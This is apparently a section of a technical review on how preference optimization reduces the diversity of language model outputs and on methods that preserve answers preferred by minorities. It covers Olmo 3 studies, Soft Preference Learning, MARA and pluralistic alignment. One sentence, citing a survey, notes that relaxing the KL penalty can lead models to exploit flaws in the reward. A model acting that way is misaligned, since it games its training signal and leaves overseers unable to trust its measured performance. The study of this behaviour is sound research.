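Best-of-N results are a weaker test. Kirk and colleagues found that best-of-16 summaries of different posts were about as varied as the fine-tuned model's, or more so, in wording and embedding distance. *Watermarking Degrades Alignment in Language Models* (2025) reports a similar result for best-of-2 with Llama-3.1-8B. The ratio of distinct words to all words, counted across the whole set of prompts, rose from 0.100 to 0.103 with one watermarking method and from 0.103 to 0.106 with another. But both studies compared answers to different prompts, which would differ even if the model had only one answer to each. The ESS fractions of 0.75 for best-of-2 and 0.12 for best-of-16 apply to repeated answers to a single prompt. The ESS that Schweisthal and colleagues measured on GSM8K does test the best-of-N formula, but it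 concerns reward ranks, not the variety of content.

### Training data, method and format

Karouzos and colleagues tried to find out which part of training causes the loss. They used 13 versions of Olmo 3, an open model with 7 billion parameters whose developers released it at every stage of training. The Think versions write out their reasoning before they answer, and the Instruct versions answer directly. Both went through supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning, in that order. The RL-Zero versions skipped the first two stages and started reinforcement learning from the base model, which has had none of this training. For each prompt in 15 tasks, the researchers drew 16 answers and measured the average embedding distance between them, leaving out the written reasoning. The table gives the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's diversity.

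| Versions | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | not used | not used | −7 | 93% |

The measured loss of diversity depends heavily on the choice of reference policy. With the fine-tuned model as p, Think lost no diversity on balance during preference optimization and reinforcement learning, while Instruct fell from 62 to 34 percent, a relative loss of 45 percent. With the base model as p, the two lost about the same amount.

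Peeperkorn and colleagues had found the steepest drop at DPO, in story writing. Karouzos and colleagues argue that where the drop occurs depends on the training data. Think's fine-tuning data came from two other models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, while Instruct's came from a wider range of sources. Instruct's fine-tuning started from the fine-tuned Think model and recovered a median of 40 percent of the lost diversity. The comparison does not completely isolate the effect of the data, because the two also started from different models, but it does show that DPO does not always cause a large drop.

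The format of the answers mattered less. When the researchers made the Think models skip their written reasoning, accuracy fell by 8 to 32 percent on six tasks with checkable answers, but diversity did not recover, except slightly in story writing.

The similarity-adjusted Vendi score measures the effective number of distinct answers among 16. Its average fell from about 3.4 for the base model to 1.8 for the final models. On GSM8K it fell to 1.3. For stories, the Think model's wording score rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while embedding distance fell from 0.54 to 0.20. Each of these numbers describes only one model's answers, so none is an ESS fraction. The researchers sampled every model at a temperature of 0.6, below the base model's recommended setting of 1, so they may have understated the base model's diversity.

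The RL-Zero versions answered 50 to 61 percent of GSM8K problems correctly, compared with 56 percent for the base model and 93 percent for Think. The formulas predict little loss of diversity when training hardly changes how often a model is right, so RL-Zero's small loss does not show that reinforcement learning is harmless without a KL penalty.

### Fewer errors, or fewer good answers?

Part of the lost variety consists of mistakes. On GSM8K, about 8.5 of the base model's 16 answers were correct, compared with about 15 of Think's. The bound for a single set of outputs from the previous section turns this into a limit on ESS. With the base model as p, the share of correct answers rose from 0.53 to 0.94, so

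E_p[w²] ≥ 0.94²/0.53 + 0.06²/0.47 ≈ 1.7,

and the ESS fraction is at most about 0.6. (The same bound holds if one averages E_p[w²] over the questions first.) A model that merely replaced wrong answers with right ones, and kept the proportions within each group, would have this fraction. A loss of 40 percent by this measure would then be pure improvement.

To separate the two effects, Karouzos and colleagues measured diversity again among correct answers only. On IFEval, which tests whether a model follows checkable instructions about format, 83 percent of the drop remained. The share was 57 to 64 percent on math, and on two programming tests it was 38 percent (MBPP) and less than 10 percent (HumanEval). This narrowing among correct answers reduces the gain from sampling several answers and taking the most common one. On a set of algebra problems, Think without its reasoning and an RL-Zero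 model were both right about 49 percent of the time, but RL-Zero's correct answers were twice as diverse. Taking the most common of 16 answers raised RL-Zero's accuracy by 15 percent and Think's by 7 percent.

Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, make the strongest case that preference optimization can increase useful variety. They argue that a measure of diversity should take quality into account, because differences between bad outputs have little value. They gave Llama and Tulu models 108 open-ended programming prompts, each of which described an input and asked for any function that processes it, and sampled 32 programs for each prompt. They counted a program as valid if it ran without error and returned a result on every test input, and counted two valid programs as different if their results differed.

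Models trained on preferences were less diverse than supervised fine-tuned ones when measured by embedding distance alone, but 0.77 standard deviations more diverse when the measure also took validity into account. This advantage was 2.49 for reinforcement learning, while DPO alone showed no clear difference. The quality-adjusted advantage was 1.54 on 100 creative writing prompts, where another language model judged quality and similarity.

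The result reverses among valid programs. Within this group, the models trained on preferences produced more duplicates than the fine-tuned models, by 1.31 standard deviations. They were more diverse overall because many more of their programs were valid. A program could also count as valid without doing anything useful.

These findings are consistent with a low ESS fraction. Suppose that 30 percent of p's programs are valid and that they are spread evenly over 100 kinds of behavior. Optimization produces q, which raises the valid share to 90 percent but spreads it evenly over only 40 of those kinds. The ESS fraction is then 0.15. A user who asks for 32 programs gets about 9 different valid behaviors from p and about 21 from q. The counts are equal at about 165 draws. After that p produces more, because q never produces the other 60 kinds.

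Song and colleagues observed such a crossover when they trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen-2.5-7B on math problems with a reward for correct final answers. During training, they counted how many problems at least one sampled answer had solved so far, and compared this with the same number of samples from the starting model. Reinforcement learning solved more of the training problems at first, but the starting model eventually solved more. Whether a model has become more or less usefully diverse therefore depends on how many answers someone intends to draw.

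### Variety lost on problems the model never solved

Another result from Song and colleagues directly tests the exponential tilt and contradicts its prediction. If every answer to a question is wrong, all the answers get the same reward, so the tilt leaves the distribution unchanged and the ESS fraction for that question is 1. The GRPO algorithm they used also gives no reward signal in this case, because it scores each answer relative to the others.

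Song and colleagues nevertheless found that training reduced the number of different answers even on questions the model had not yet solved. They attribute this to transfer between questions, where learning to concentrate on one answer to solved questions also makes the model's answers to unsolved questions less varied. Such transfer is plausible because a neural network uses the same parameters for every question, but the formula for the optimum treats each prompt separately and so does not account for it.

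"Unsolved" here means that no sampled answer had been correct so far, so some of these questions may have had very rare correct answers. That would not explain the loss, since a correct answer that is never sampled cannot earn a reward. The version of GRPO they used also had the flawed KL penalty described earlier, but either kind of penalty should pull the model back toward its original answers.

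An ESS estimate from the actual probabilities of p and q would include this loss, but a prediction from reward scores would not, because it assumes that training reaches the optimum for each prompt. For an audit of a finished model, measured weights are therefore more reliable than weights calculated from the reward and β.

### Opinions in a model's answers

The losses were especially large on questions about values. On PRISM, a dataset that includes contested topics, the Think version of Olmo 3 lost 78 percent of the base model's diversity. Its answers still contradicted one another more often than they agreed, while the Instruct version's answers did not. Karouzos and colleagues could not tell whether Think's contradictions reflected different points of view or inconsistency. They warn that a model could keep a high diversity score while dropping some viewpoints, or get a low score while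 keeping the ones that matter most.

*Demographic Pluralism* measured how closely models match the distribution of human survey answers in GlobalOpinionQA, across 2,088 questions and 131 countries. When the prompt named only the country, the Jensen–Shannon distance between the model's answers and the survey (zero is a perfect match) was 0.32 for Mistral-7B and 0.39 to 0.42 for three other models.

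These distances don't show what preference optimization did, because all four models had already received further training and the paper does not compare them with earlier versions. It also estimated their answers at a temperature of 0.1, which turns a 60–40 split into 98–2, so the temperature alone could make less popular opinions nearly disappear.

A model can also describe a distribution correctly and fail to reproduce it. *Sample What You Say* (Arabi, Smith and Yadav, 2026) asked Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct to flip a coin that lands heads 0.5 percent of the time, and the model gave heads a probability of 68 percent. The model could name the type and parameters of five of six common types of distribution. Larger models were no better at sampling. The paper cites two other 2026 papers with evidence that post-training (fine-tuning and preference optimization together) makes this mismatch worse.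 So a model that rarely generates a minority opinion may still be able to report how many people hold it.

Models show a related bias when they summarize people's opinions. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) collected 1,000 opinions from people in the United States on each of two questions and asked the participants whether they considered their own view a minority one. Every tested model's summaries represented the self-described minority less well. Preference optimization could be the cause, but a summary that gives more space to common views would produce the same pattern.

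To test directly whether minority-preferred answers disappear first, researchers could ask a model survey questions before and after preference optimization and compare each option's survival ratio with its public support. For a question that splits the public 60–40, with both options starting at equal probability and β = 0.1, the formula in the earlier section predicts that the minority's option keeps about 3 percent of its initial probability. None of the opinion studies described here makes this comparison. The public versions of Olmo 3 would allow a partial one, but researchers would also have to measure preferences in the training data, because the model's DPO stage did not train on votes from the people surveyed.

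## Can training keep the outputs that minorities prefer?

Training can keep more of the outputs that minorities prefer, but most methods for preserving diversity have a different aim. Some methods try to give each answer a probability equal to the share of people who prefer it, while others try to make all good answers equally likely. If there are two answers and 20 percent of people prefer one of them, the first kind of method would give that answer a 20 percent probability. The second kind would give it 50 percent if both answers count as good, and almost nothing if only the other one does.

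### Replacing the KL penalty with entropy

Xiao and colleagues looked for a penalty that would make the optimized policy reproduce the votes exactly, assuming that the reward model is right. They add a term R(q(y)) to the reward and ask which R makes the optimum equal to exp(r(y)) divided by its sum over all answers. Setting the derivative of the objective to zero and substituting this target leads to the equation

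q R″(q) + 2R′(q) + 1/q = 0.

The first two terms are the second derivative of q × R(q), so integrating twice gives

R(q) = −log q + C₁ + C₂/q.

The constants do not affect the optimum, so only the −log q term matters. Its average over q is the entropy of q, a measure of how spread out the policy is. The formula no longer contains the reference policy p, so an 80–20 vote produces an 80–20 policy even if p almost never gave the minority's answer.

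Dropping p also removes what kept the model's text readable. If a prompt has a million sensible answers with a reward of 10 and a trillion nonsensical ones with a reward of 0, the sensible answers get only 2 percent of the probability. When Xiao and colleagues trained the small model OPT-1.3B without p, its perplexity, which measures how unpredictable each token is, was 2,344, compared with about 7 after ordinary training. The increase was much smaller for Llama-2-7B, whose perplexity was 7.15 without p and 5.48 after ordinary training.

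Conditional preference matching, the practical version of the method, uses the entropy term only for answers whose probability under p is above a cutoff, and keeps a KL penalty for the rest. The optimum is proportional to exp(r(y)) above the cutoff and to p(y) × exp(r(y)) below it. A view that p rarely expresses therefore gets no help, because it falls below the cutoff along with nonsense. The tested cutoffs, from 0.1 to 0.5, are far above the probability of any long answer, so the code presumably applies the rule to single tokens. In that case, the result holds only approximately for whole answers.

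To test the method, they drew two answers to each prompt and compared how the trained model and the reward model divided probability between them. The average KL divergence fell from 2.23 to 1.57 nats on Llama-2-7B and from 1.16 to 0.68 on OPT-1.3B. A large mismatch remains. A model would have a divergence of 1.57 nats if, in each pair, it put nearly all the probability on an answer to which the reward model gave 21 percent.

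The better match came with less variety in the Llama comparison, where the entropy of the outputs fell from 1.05 to 0.79 while the average answer grew from 108 to 254 tokens. Xiao and colleagues suggest that the cutoff concentrates the model on answers that were already likely. The target was the reward model's preferences, so the experiment does not test whether the outputs match what people want.

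### Separating variety from closeness to p

The KL divergence from p is a difference between two quantities. One is the cross-entropy H(q, p), the average of −log p(y) over answers drawn from q, which is high when q produces text that p finds unlikely. The other is the entropy H(q). Slocum and colleagues give each its own coefficient in a method called Soft Preference Learning, which maximizes

average reward + α × H(q) − β × H(q, p).

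With two answers, of which a share s of people prefer y, the optimum is

q(y) ∝ p(y)^(β/α) × s^(1/α).

Setting α equal to β gives ordinary KL-regularized training. With α = 1, the votes enter in proportion, but p still has some influence unless β is 0. If β is 0, the objective is the same as preference matching. In the earlier example, where 60 percent of people prefer tea and p recommends coffee 99 percent of the time, a model trained with α = 1 and β = 0.1 recommends tea 49 percent of the time.

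For a given β, the optimum is also the ordinary optimized policy with the probability of each complete answer raised to the power β/α. The ratio α/β therefore acts like a temperature on complete answers. At β = 0.1, proportional shares require a temperature of 10.

Slocum and colleagues trained Mistral-7B-Instruct on the HH-RLHF preference data and compared their method with DPO at various token temperatures. They drew 16 answers to each of 500 prompts and plotted three measures of diversity against three of quality. Their method gave a better tradeoff than DPO with token temperature in all nine combinations. In six of the nine, it beat every sampling method they tried, including those that discard unlikely tokens.

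They also tested math problems, counting a problem as solved if any of 128 answers was correct. On the hardest problems in GSM8K, DPO solved 49 percent, DPO at its best temperature 54 percent, and Soft Preference Learning at α/β = 1.1 58 percent. On easier problems, the extra variety mostly lowered accuracy. With one attempt per easy problem, DPO was right 34 percent of the time and Soft Preference Learning 24 percent. When both methods discarded unlikely tokens, the results on hard problems were mixed.

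Another experiment is more relevant to minority opinion. The researchers drew 32 responses to each of 60 statements from the Political Compass test, and another language model rated how strongly each response agreed. At α/β = 2, responses to the same statement varied more in their stance than DPO's did. DPO at a token temperature of 1.4 produced about as much variation, but its responses were less coherent. Nobody compared these stances with the public's, so it is unclear whether the wider range reflects public opinion.

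The settings that worked well are far from proportional. At α/β = 2 and β = 0.1, α is 0.2, and an answer preferred by a 20 percent minority gets 0.1 percent of the probability when p is even. This is a thousand times its share under ordinary training, but only one two-hundredth of its support. Slocum and colleagues found that performance was best between the ordinary and proportional settings, and that quality declined at higher α.

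Nonsense is one likely reason for the decline. Suppose that at some step the model gives the right token nearly all the probability and each of 32,000 others a one in ten million chance. When these probabilities are raised to the power 0.1, each of the other tokens has a fifth of the right token's weight, and their combined weight is more than 6,000 times as large as the right token's. The trained models nevertheless stayed mostly readable at a whole-answer temperature of 11. Training probably stopped well short of the optimum, because it compares only real answers, and most nonsense never appears among them.

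### Is the disagreement worth keeping?

Slocum and colleagues' other explanation for the loss of quality is labeling errors. A policy that matches the votes also reproduces the mistakes in them. If every pair in HH-RLHF had one answer that was truly better, and raters made independent mistakes at the same rate, the 37 percent disagreement rate mentioned earlier would mean that each rater was wrong about a quarter of the time. A proportional policy would then return the worse answer a quarter of the time. If p gives both answers equal probability, the ordinary optimum at β = 0.1 would return the worse answer about one time in 77,000.

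This is a serious objection to using α = 1 everywhere. An intermediate value helps when error rates are small. With α = 0.5 and an even p, a 10 percent error rate on a question with one right answer leaves the wrong answer with 1.2 percent. A 40 percent minority keeps 31 percent. But a 10 percent minority with a real preference is also cut to 1.2 percent, because the formula depends only on the vote share.

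Xiao and colleagues avoid part of the problem by asking for proportional shares only on prompts that have no single correct answer. Someone still has to decide which prompts those are, and the ratings on them can still contain errors. A developer could also ask the same people the same question again, as Aiyer and Shao suggest for measuring how strongly people feel. This would help distinguish raters who consistently disagree with each other from those who switch sides because they are indifferent or careless. Training a separate reward model for each group would also help, if the groups are known.

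Some random variation is worth keeping even when it reflects no firm opinion, as in Slocum and colleagues' example of the two synonyms. A writer who uses both words sounds more natural than one who always uses the same one. The noise objection applies to votes for answers that are actually worse.

### Other divergences

Changing the KL penalty to another divergence is a smaller modification, and researchers disagree about whether it helps. Many of the alternatives are f-divergences, which average a convex function f of the weight w over p. Maximizing the reward minus β times such a divergence gives

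w(y) = (f′)⁻¹((r(y) − λ)/β),

where λ makes the probabilities sum to 1 and the formula applies wherever the weight is positive. The weight depends only on the reward, so answers with equal rewards keep their ratio under p, which is why the bias that Xiao and colleagues describe persists under every f-divergence. They add that the alternatives lose an advantage of the KL penalty, which does match the votes when β = 1 and p is uniform. Only the KL divergence gives the exponential weights that this requires.

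Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Choice of Divergence* that the choice matters a great deal. They use the forward KL and Jensen–Shannon divergences to make the model keep "rehearsing" answers drawn from the initial policy. In their experiments on math problems and database queries, this improved the accuracy of a single attempt and the chance that at least one of several attempts was right. It also kept the model from forgetting skills outside the training tasks.

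These results do not contradict Xiao and colleagues. The tasks had checkable answers, and a divergence that penalizes dropping answers can keep more of the correct solutions p could already produce without matching the share of people who prefer each answer. The table shows the probability of a minority's answer at the optimum in two cases. In the first, 20 percent of people prefer it and p gives both answers equal probability. In the second, 40 percent prefer it but p produces it only 5 percent of the time.

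| Penalty | 20% support, 50% under p | 40% support, 5% under p |
|---|---|---|
| KL, β = 0.1 | 0.0001% | 0.09% |
| Forward KL, β = 0.1 | 3.5% | 1.0% |
| Soft Preference Learning, α = 0.2, β = 0.1 | 0.1% | 2.9% |
| Soft Preference Learning, α = 1, β = 0.1 | 20% | 33% |
| Preference matching | 20% | 40% |

Forward KL gives the minority's answer far more probability than the ordinary KL penalty does, but still much less than the share of people who prefer it. In the second case, the ESS fraction ranks the methods in almost the reverse order of how well they preserve this answer, because raising a neglected group's share moves q further from p. The fraction is 0.95 for the KL penalty, which nearly erases the minority's answer, and 0.28 for preference matching, which raises the answer to its proper share.

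Other work is less favorable to changing the divergence. *SAGE* (2026) surveys attempts to weaken or replace the KL penalty when training with verifiable rewards, and concludes that they can widen the range of solutions but often destabilize training, with the model exploiting flaws in the reward or becoming less accurate on a single attempt. *Diverse Preference Optimization* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier DPO experiments in which the ordinary KL divergence gave the best accuracy and the least diversity, while forward KL gave the most diversity but somewhat lower accuracy.

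### Making all good answers equally likely

GX-Chen and colleagues keep the KL penalty and change the reward. Their method, Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation or MARA, sets a threshold τ above which an answer counts as good. From each batch of sampled answers it picks an anchor z, the good answer with the highest probability under p. Every good answer then gets the reward

r̄(y) = r(z) + β × (log p(z) − log p(y)),

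and the others keep their original rewards. Substituting this into the exponential tilt, p(y) cancels:

p(y) × exp(r̄(y)/β) = p(z) × exp(r(z)/β).

The right-hand side is the same for every good answer, so for a fixed anchor all good answers become equally likely. Good answers that p produced less often get a larger bonus. Sinha and colleagues' inverse probability scaling also offsets the advantage of common answers, but it uses their current probability under the policy. GX-Chen and colleagues tested MARA on language models, using tasks with and without checkable answers, and on a model that designs molecules. They report more diversity with no loss of quality.

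MARA restores diversity only among answers that already score well under the pooled reward. In the earlier survey on income inequality, 55 percent choose a higher minimum wage, 20 percent education, 15 percent a basic income and 10 percent lower taxes. If the rewards fit these votes, the last three options score 1.0, 1.3 and 1.7 below the first. With τ set 1.5 below the top, β = 0.1, an even p and the minimum wage as the anchor, the first three options each get a third of the outputs and lower taxes almost never appears. Basic income therefore gets about twice its share of the vote. A slightly lower threshold would give each of the four options a quarter.

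A suitable threshold is harder to choose for opinions than for math. If the range of rewards is unknown, GX-Chen and colleagues suggest setting it at a high percentile of the rewards in each batch. That works for finding the best stories, but on a contested question it may exclude the answers that only a minority prefers.

MARA's target gives each good answer equal probability, so a view gets more probability when more answers express it. If ten good answers recommend coffee and ninety recommend tea, the tea answers get 90 percent of the probability, regardless of how many people prefer tea. Giving each view equal probability would require first grouping the answers by meaning, as it would with inverse probability scaling.

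*Forty Shades of Blue*, a 2026 workshop paper, also uses a quality threshold. It trains one model to behave differently depending on a numbered token in the prompt. Its aims include pluralistic perspectives, but it rewards differences between outputs only when their quality exceeds a level set separately for each prompt.

### Training on rare good answers

Diverse Preference Optimization changes which pairs of answers the model learns from and keeps the reward and the DPO loss the same. A common way to build such pairs is to sample several answers and contrast the highest-scoring with the lowest-scoring. Lanchantin and colleagues instead form one group of answers near the top of the reward range and another near the bottom. They choose the rarest answer from the top group and reject the most common one from the bottom group. A parameter ρ sets the width of both groups as a percentage of the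 range, and at ρ = 0 the method is ordinary DPO. The method can measure rarity by an answer's probability under the model, by how unusual its words are, or by another language model's judgment.

In one test, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had to invent a person with a first name, a birthplace and an occupation. Before this training, the model chose the name Astrid more than 10 percent of the time. Any answer in the correct format had a reward of 1, so the selected pairs favored rare valid answers over common ones. Each model then generated 10,000 people. The share of distinct values among the valid answers, averaged over the three attributes, was 24 percent for the original model, 9 percent after DPO on freshly sampled answers, and 54 percent after the same kind of training with the new pairs. Diversity with the new pairs was more than six times as high as after DPO, a difference of 45.6 percentage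 points that the paper reports as 45.6 percent.

Sampling fresh answers during training probably helps because an answer that becomes common is no longer selected for being rare. With pairs fixed in advance, the average was 45 to 46 percent.

In the second test, the model had to list five words that could appear in a story with a given title. At ρ = 30 percent, it used 74.6 percent more distinct words than after DPO, with a 6.4 percent lower quality score. For full stories written from these keywords, the gain in distinct words shrank to 15 percent. The reward model that selected the training pairs also scored quality, so the comparison would miss any flaws that model doesn't detect.

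These experiments measure variety in names and words. A minority's answer benefits only if its pooled reward puts it in the top group. In the earlier example with four kinds of answer, kind 2 had the lowest reward because only a minority preferred it. In a pool containing all four kinds, with ρ = 30 percent, the bottom group would contain only kind 2 and the top group only kind 3. The method would then train the model to prefer kind 3 to kind 2, as DPO would.

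### Comparing image models at equal reward

Preference optimization for images involves the same tradeoff between reward and diversity. A model trained for less time usually has a lower reward and more diversity, so a method can look better at preserving diversity just because it has optimized less. In *iADD*, Neupane, Adhikari and colleagues (2026) therefore plot diversity against reward throughout training and compare methods at similar reward levels.

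Neupane and colleagues' method, iADD, fine-tunes Stable Diffusion 1.4, which here removes noise in 20 steps. Ordinary reinforcement learning updates the model at every step. iADD first updates only five steps, spread over the whole process, then 10, 15 and finally 20. Neupane and colleagues argue that changes to early steps influence the image more, so a few of them are enough to raise the reward, and that updating fewer steps shrinks the distribution less. During training, iADD also follows four partial images per prompt, copies the promising ones and drops the others.

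The table compares iADD with two recent methods on prompts about animals doing unusual things. The reward measures how well an image matches its prompt. The Inception Score rises when images are recognizable and varied, and the last column is the average visual difference between images for the same prompt.

| Method | Reward | Inception Score | Difference within a prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| DanceGRPO | 0.389 | 1.275 | 0.762 |
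| BranchGRPO | 0.385 | 1.292 | 0.745 |
| iADD | 0.383 | 1.304 | 0.769 |
| iADD combined with GRPO | 0.413 | 1.294 | 0.778 |

iADD was somewhat more diverse than either alternative by both measures, at nearly the same reward. Combining it with GRPO raised both the reward and the differences among outputs for the same prompt, so at least some of the usual loss of diversity is avoidable. However, these improvements are small, and the Inception Score mixes image quality with variety.

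iADD also did better on what Neupane and colleagues call rare prompts, but these are requests that the original model seldom fulfills. It passed a fixed reward level on 78 percent of attempts at such prompts, compared with 62 percent for DanceGRPO and 57 percent for BranchGRPO. Success at drawing an unusual scene says nothing about whether the images suit people with unusual tastes. In a separate study, 40 raters chose the best image from four methods for each of 30 prompts, and they picked iADD more often than two older reinforcement learning methods. The published result pools their choices. Tallying them by rater could show whether some people consistently preferred a kind of image that the training had made less common.

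## What does the loss mean for pluralistic alignment?

Pluralistic alignment is the aim of building AI systems that serve people with different values and preferences. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore et al., 2024) distinguishes three ways for a model to do this. It can present every reasonable answer to a question, answer from a perspective the user requests, or give each answer as often as a chosen population would. A low ESS fraction means something different in each case.

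### Presenting the range of reasonable answers

An Overton-pluralistic model presents all reasonable answers to a question, and it can do so in a single response. Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if a large part of the population would agree with it. The name comes from the Overton window, a political science term for the range of ideas the public considers acceptable.

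ESS is irrelevant to this aim, which concerns the range of views within each response. Suppose that a tenth of p's answers about income inequality explain all four policies from the earlier survey, and the rest argue for just one. A tuned model that gives only the balanced answers, in their original proportions, has an ESS fraction of 0.1. If it always gives the same balanced answer, the fraction is close to zero. In both cases, every user reads about all four policies. Leaving p unchanged gives a fraction of 1, but nine users in ten see only one view.

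The survey *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026), which covers work up to October 2026, suggests two measures that do fit. Coverage is the share of people's views that the model presents, and validity is the share of the presented views that people support. A response that explains three of the four policies and adds one that nobody supports scores 75 percent on both.

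Preference optimization could teach a model to present several perspectives or to pick one. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) reports the view that current training is compatible with Overton pluralism, since long chatbot answers usually include several perspectives. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) uses reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to train one small model specifically to do this. But Sorensen and colleagues point out that people tend to favor assertive answers, so training on their votes may teach a model to pick a side. They also warn that presenting poorly supported views as equal to well-supported ones creates false balance, and suggest stating how much support each view has.

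### Taking a requested perspective

A steerable model answers faithfully from whatever perspective the user specifies, such as a culture, a school of thought or a value. Its answers need to vary between instructions more than between samples from the same prompt. A model that always recommends coffee when asked for a coffee drinker's view, and always tea when asked for a tea drinker's, is perfectly steerable even though its recommendation for each prompt never varies.

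The ESS fraction compares p and q on one prompt, so it cannot show whether answers to two different instructions have become alike. It may also be low because q follows an instruction more reliably than p does. If p follows the instruction in 30 percent of its answers and q keeps only those, the fraction is 0.3.

Wu and Bodhwani propose testing steering against a group's actual survey answers:

improvement = D(default answers, group's answers) − D(steered answers, group's answers),

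where D is a distance between distributions. The result is positive if the instruction moves the model toward the group. A model that reacts to a group's name with a stereotype also changes its answers, but the result can then be negative.

A low fraction is a warning sign when a user asks for the perspective of a group whose members disagree. If a user asks what Canadians think about a contested tax and the model gives the same opinion every time, its answers hide the disagreement among Canadians.

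### Matching a population

Distributional pluralism is the closest of the three to what ESS measures. The model should give each answer as often as a chosen population does, so the target is the population's distribution, h, and not the reference policy. If p already matched h, any ESS fraction below 1 would be a failure. Otherwise, by the standard definition, a perfectly matched model has an ESS fraction of

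1 / Σ h(y)²/p(y).

If p recommends coffee and tea equally often but 95 percent of the public prefers coffee, a q that matches the public has an effective sample size fraction of 0.55. A low fraction is therefore a reason to compare q with survey data, and only that comparison can show that q fails to represent the public.

Sorensen and colleagues made such a comparison on GlobalOpinionQA. The table gives the Jensen–Shannon distance between models' answers and people's answers.

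| Model | US, before alignment | US, after | Japan, before | Japan, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.43 | 0.56 | 0.47 | 0.57 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.37 | 0.53 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| Gemma 7B | 0.36 | 0.52 | 0.33 | 0.51 |
| GPT-3 | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.43 |

Every model in the table moved away from both populations after alignment. But on a personality questionnaire GPT-3 moved closer, from 0.60 to 0.44, though the researchers were unsure how its two versions were related. The models are also old. "Alignment" here includes supervised fine-tuning, so the table does not isolate the effect of preference optimization.

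A model can match a population's overall answers exactly and still make large errors about the groups within it. Wu and Bodhwani imagine two groups of equal size, one choosing option A 80 percent of the time and the other 20 percent. A model that swaps the two groups' answers matches the whole population exactly but is wrong by 60 percentage points for each group.

Matching a population is also the wrong goal for some uses. Sorensen and colleagues give the example of customer support, where a company needs predictable answers, and note that a model that copies a population will repeat its harmful opinions in proportion to how common they are. Researchers have still concentrated on matching populations and on steering. Wu and Bodhwani counted 18 tests of distributional pluralism, 16 of steering and only 4 of Overton pluralism among the 29 papers that met their strictest criteria, with some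 papers counted more than once.

### Are users worse off on average?

A model could lose diversity and still give people answers they value. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, study this question with a concept from voting theory. Each user assigns every answer a utility between 0 and 1. The distortion of a training method is the largest possible value, over all populations, reference policies and KL limits, of

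(highest average utility within the KL limit) / (average utility of the trained policy),

given unlimited data. A distortion of 3 means that, in the worst case, users get a third of what they could have had.

The developer sees only users' choices between two responses. Gölz and colleagues assume that a user prefers y₁ to y₂ with probability σ(η(u(y₁) − u(y₂))), where u is that user's utility and η measures how decisively people choose. (They write η as β, but it is unrelated to the KL penalty.) The table gives their main bounds for large η.

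| Method | Distortion without a KL limit | Distortion with a KL limit |
|---|---|---|
| Any method, one comparison per user | at least η/2 | at least η/2 |
| Nash learning from human feedback | η/2 | η/2 |
| RLHF and DPO | between η and η²/4 | at least exponential in η |

A three-answer example, adapted from their proof, shows how RLHF can do so badly. Let η be 10. One user in 5,000 values answer b at 1 and the other two answers at 0. Everyone else values c at 1, a at 0.1 and b at 0. Answer c wins nearly every comparison, but it loses to b slightly more often than to a because of the few users who value b. If almost all comparisons involve c, the reward model ranks b above a. Suppose also that p almost never produces c and splits its answers evenly between a and b. With a KL limit of log 2, RLHF moves nearly all the probability to b, for an average utility of 0.0002. Moving it to a would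 have given 0.1, 500 times as much. The ESS fraction is about 0.5 either way.

In *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, Oko, Ulichney and colleagues reply to Gölz and colleagues that the exponential loss comes from a mismatch between the answers people compare and the answers p produces. Haghtalab is an author of both papers. The reply analyzes RLHF with reward clipping, which confines rewards to a fixed range. Let B be an upper limit on the log of the ratio of an answer's probability in the comparison data to its probability under p. In a representative case, the distortion grows as η × B, ignoring logarithmic factors. If the two distributions match, it grows only as η, the best possible up to a constant. Gölz and colleagues had left the matched case open.

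*Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* makes RLHF look reasonable under ordinary conditions, since labelers typically compare answers drawn from the reference policy. A developer who reuses old comparisons to train a new model can be less confident, although the paper describes the loss as moderate unless the mismatch between the compared answers and the reference policy is extreme.

However, a good average does not imply that minorities do well. Nash learning, which has the best guarantee in the table, looks for a policy that no other allowed policy can beat in more than half of comparisons. Halpern and colleagues note that when one answer wins a majority against every other, the unrestricted version of this method gives that answer every time, even if the majority is only 51 percent.

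### Why votes hide strength of preference

The logistic curve flattens as preferences get stronger. At η = 5, a user who values one answer 0.5 more than another picks it 92 percent of the time. Doubling the difference to 1 raises that to only 99 percent. Pooled votes therefore give intense preferences too little weight compared with mild ones.

Gölz and colleagues use this to prove that some loss is unavoidable. Suppose about 2.5 percent of users value one answer at 1 and all the others at 0, while the remaining users value that answer at 0 and every other answer at 0.01. At η = 5, every comparison splits evenly, even though that answer has about 2.5 times the average utility of any other. With one comparison per user, no method can find the minority's favorite except by guessing.

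*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany et al., 2025) proves more generally that anonymous votes cannot reveal which answers have the highest average reward. One proof starts with any population, multiplies everyone's rewards by a large number γ, and adds indifferent users until the original population makes up only 1/γ of the total. The average rewards are unchanged, but almost everyone is now indifferent, so the votes approach coin flips. Since this works for any starting population, nearly identical votes can come from populations whose average rewards rank the answers completely differently.

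Their example about summaries shows what can go wrong. Three groups of equal size assign these rewards:

| Group | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| B | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 1.33 | 1 | 1.33 |

Medium summaries have the lowest average reward but win 50.3 percent of comparisons with either alternative, so pooled votes rank them first. If the reference policy chooses all three options equally often and β = 0.1, the optimal policy for the pooled votes writes medium summaries 36 percent of the time, while the optimal policy for the true average rewards writes them 2 percent of the time. The policy based on average rewards serves users better on average, but its ESS fraction is 0.69, compared with more than 0.99 for the policy based on pooled votes.

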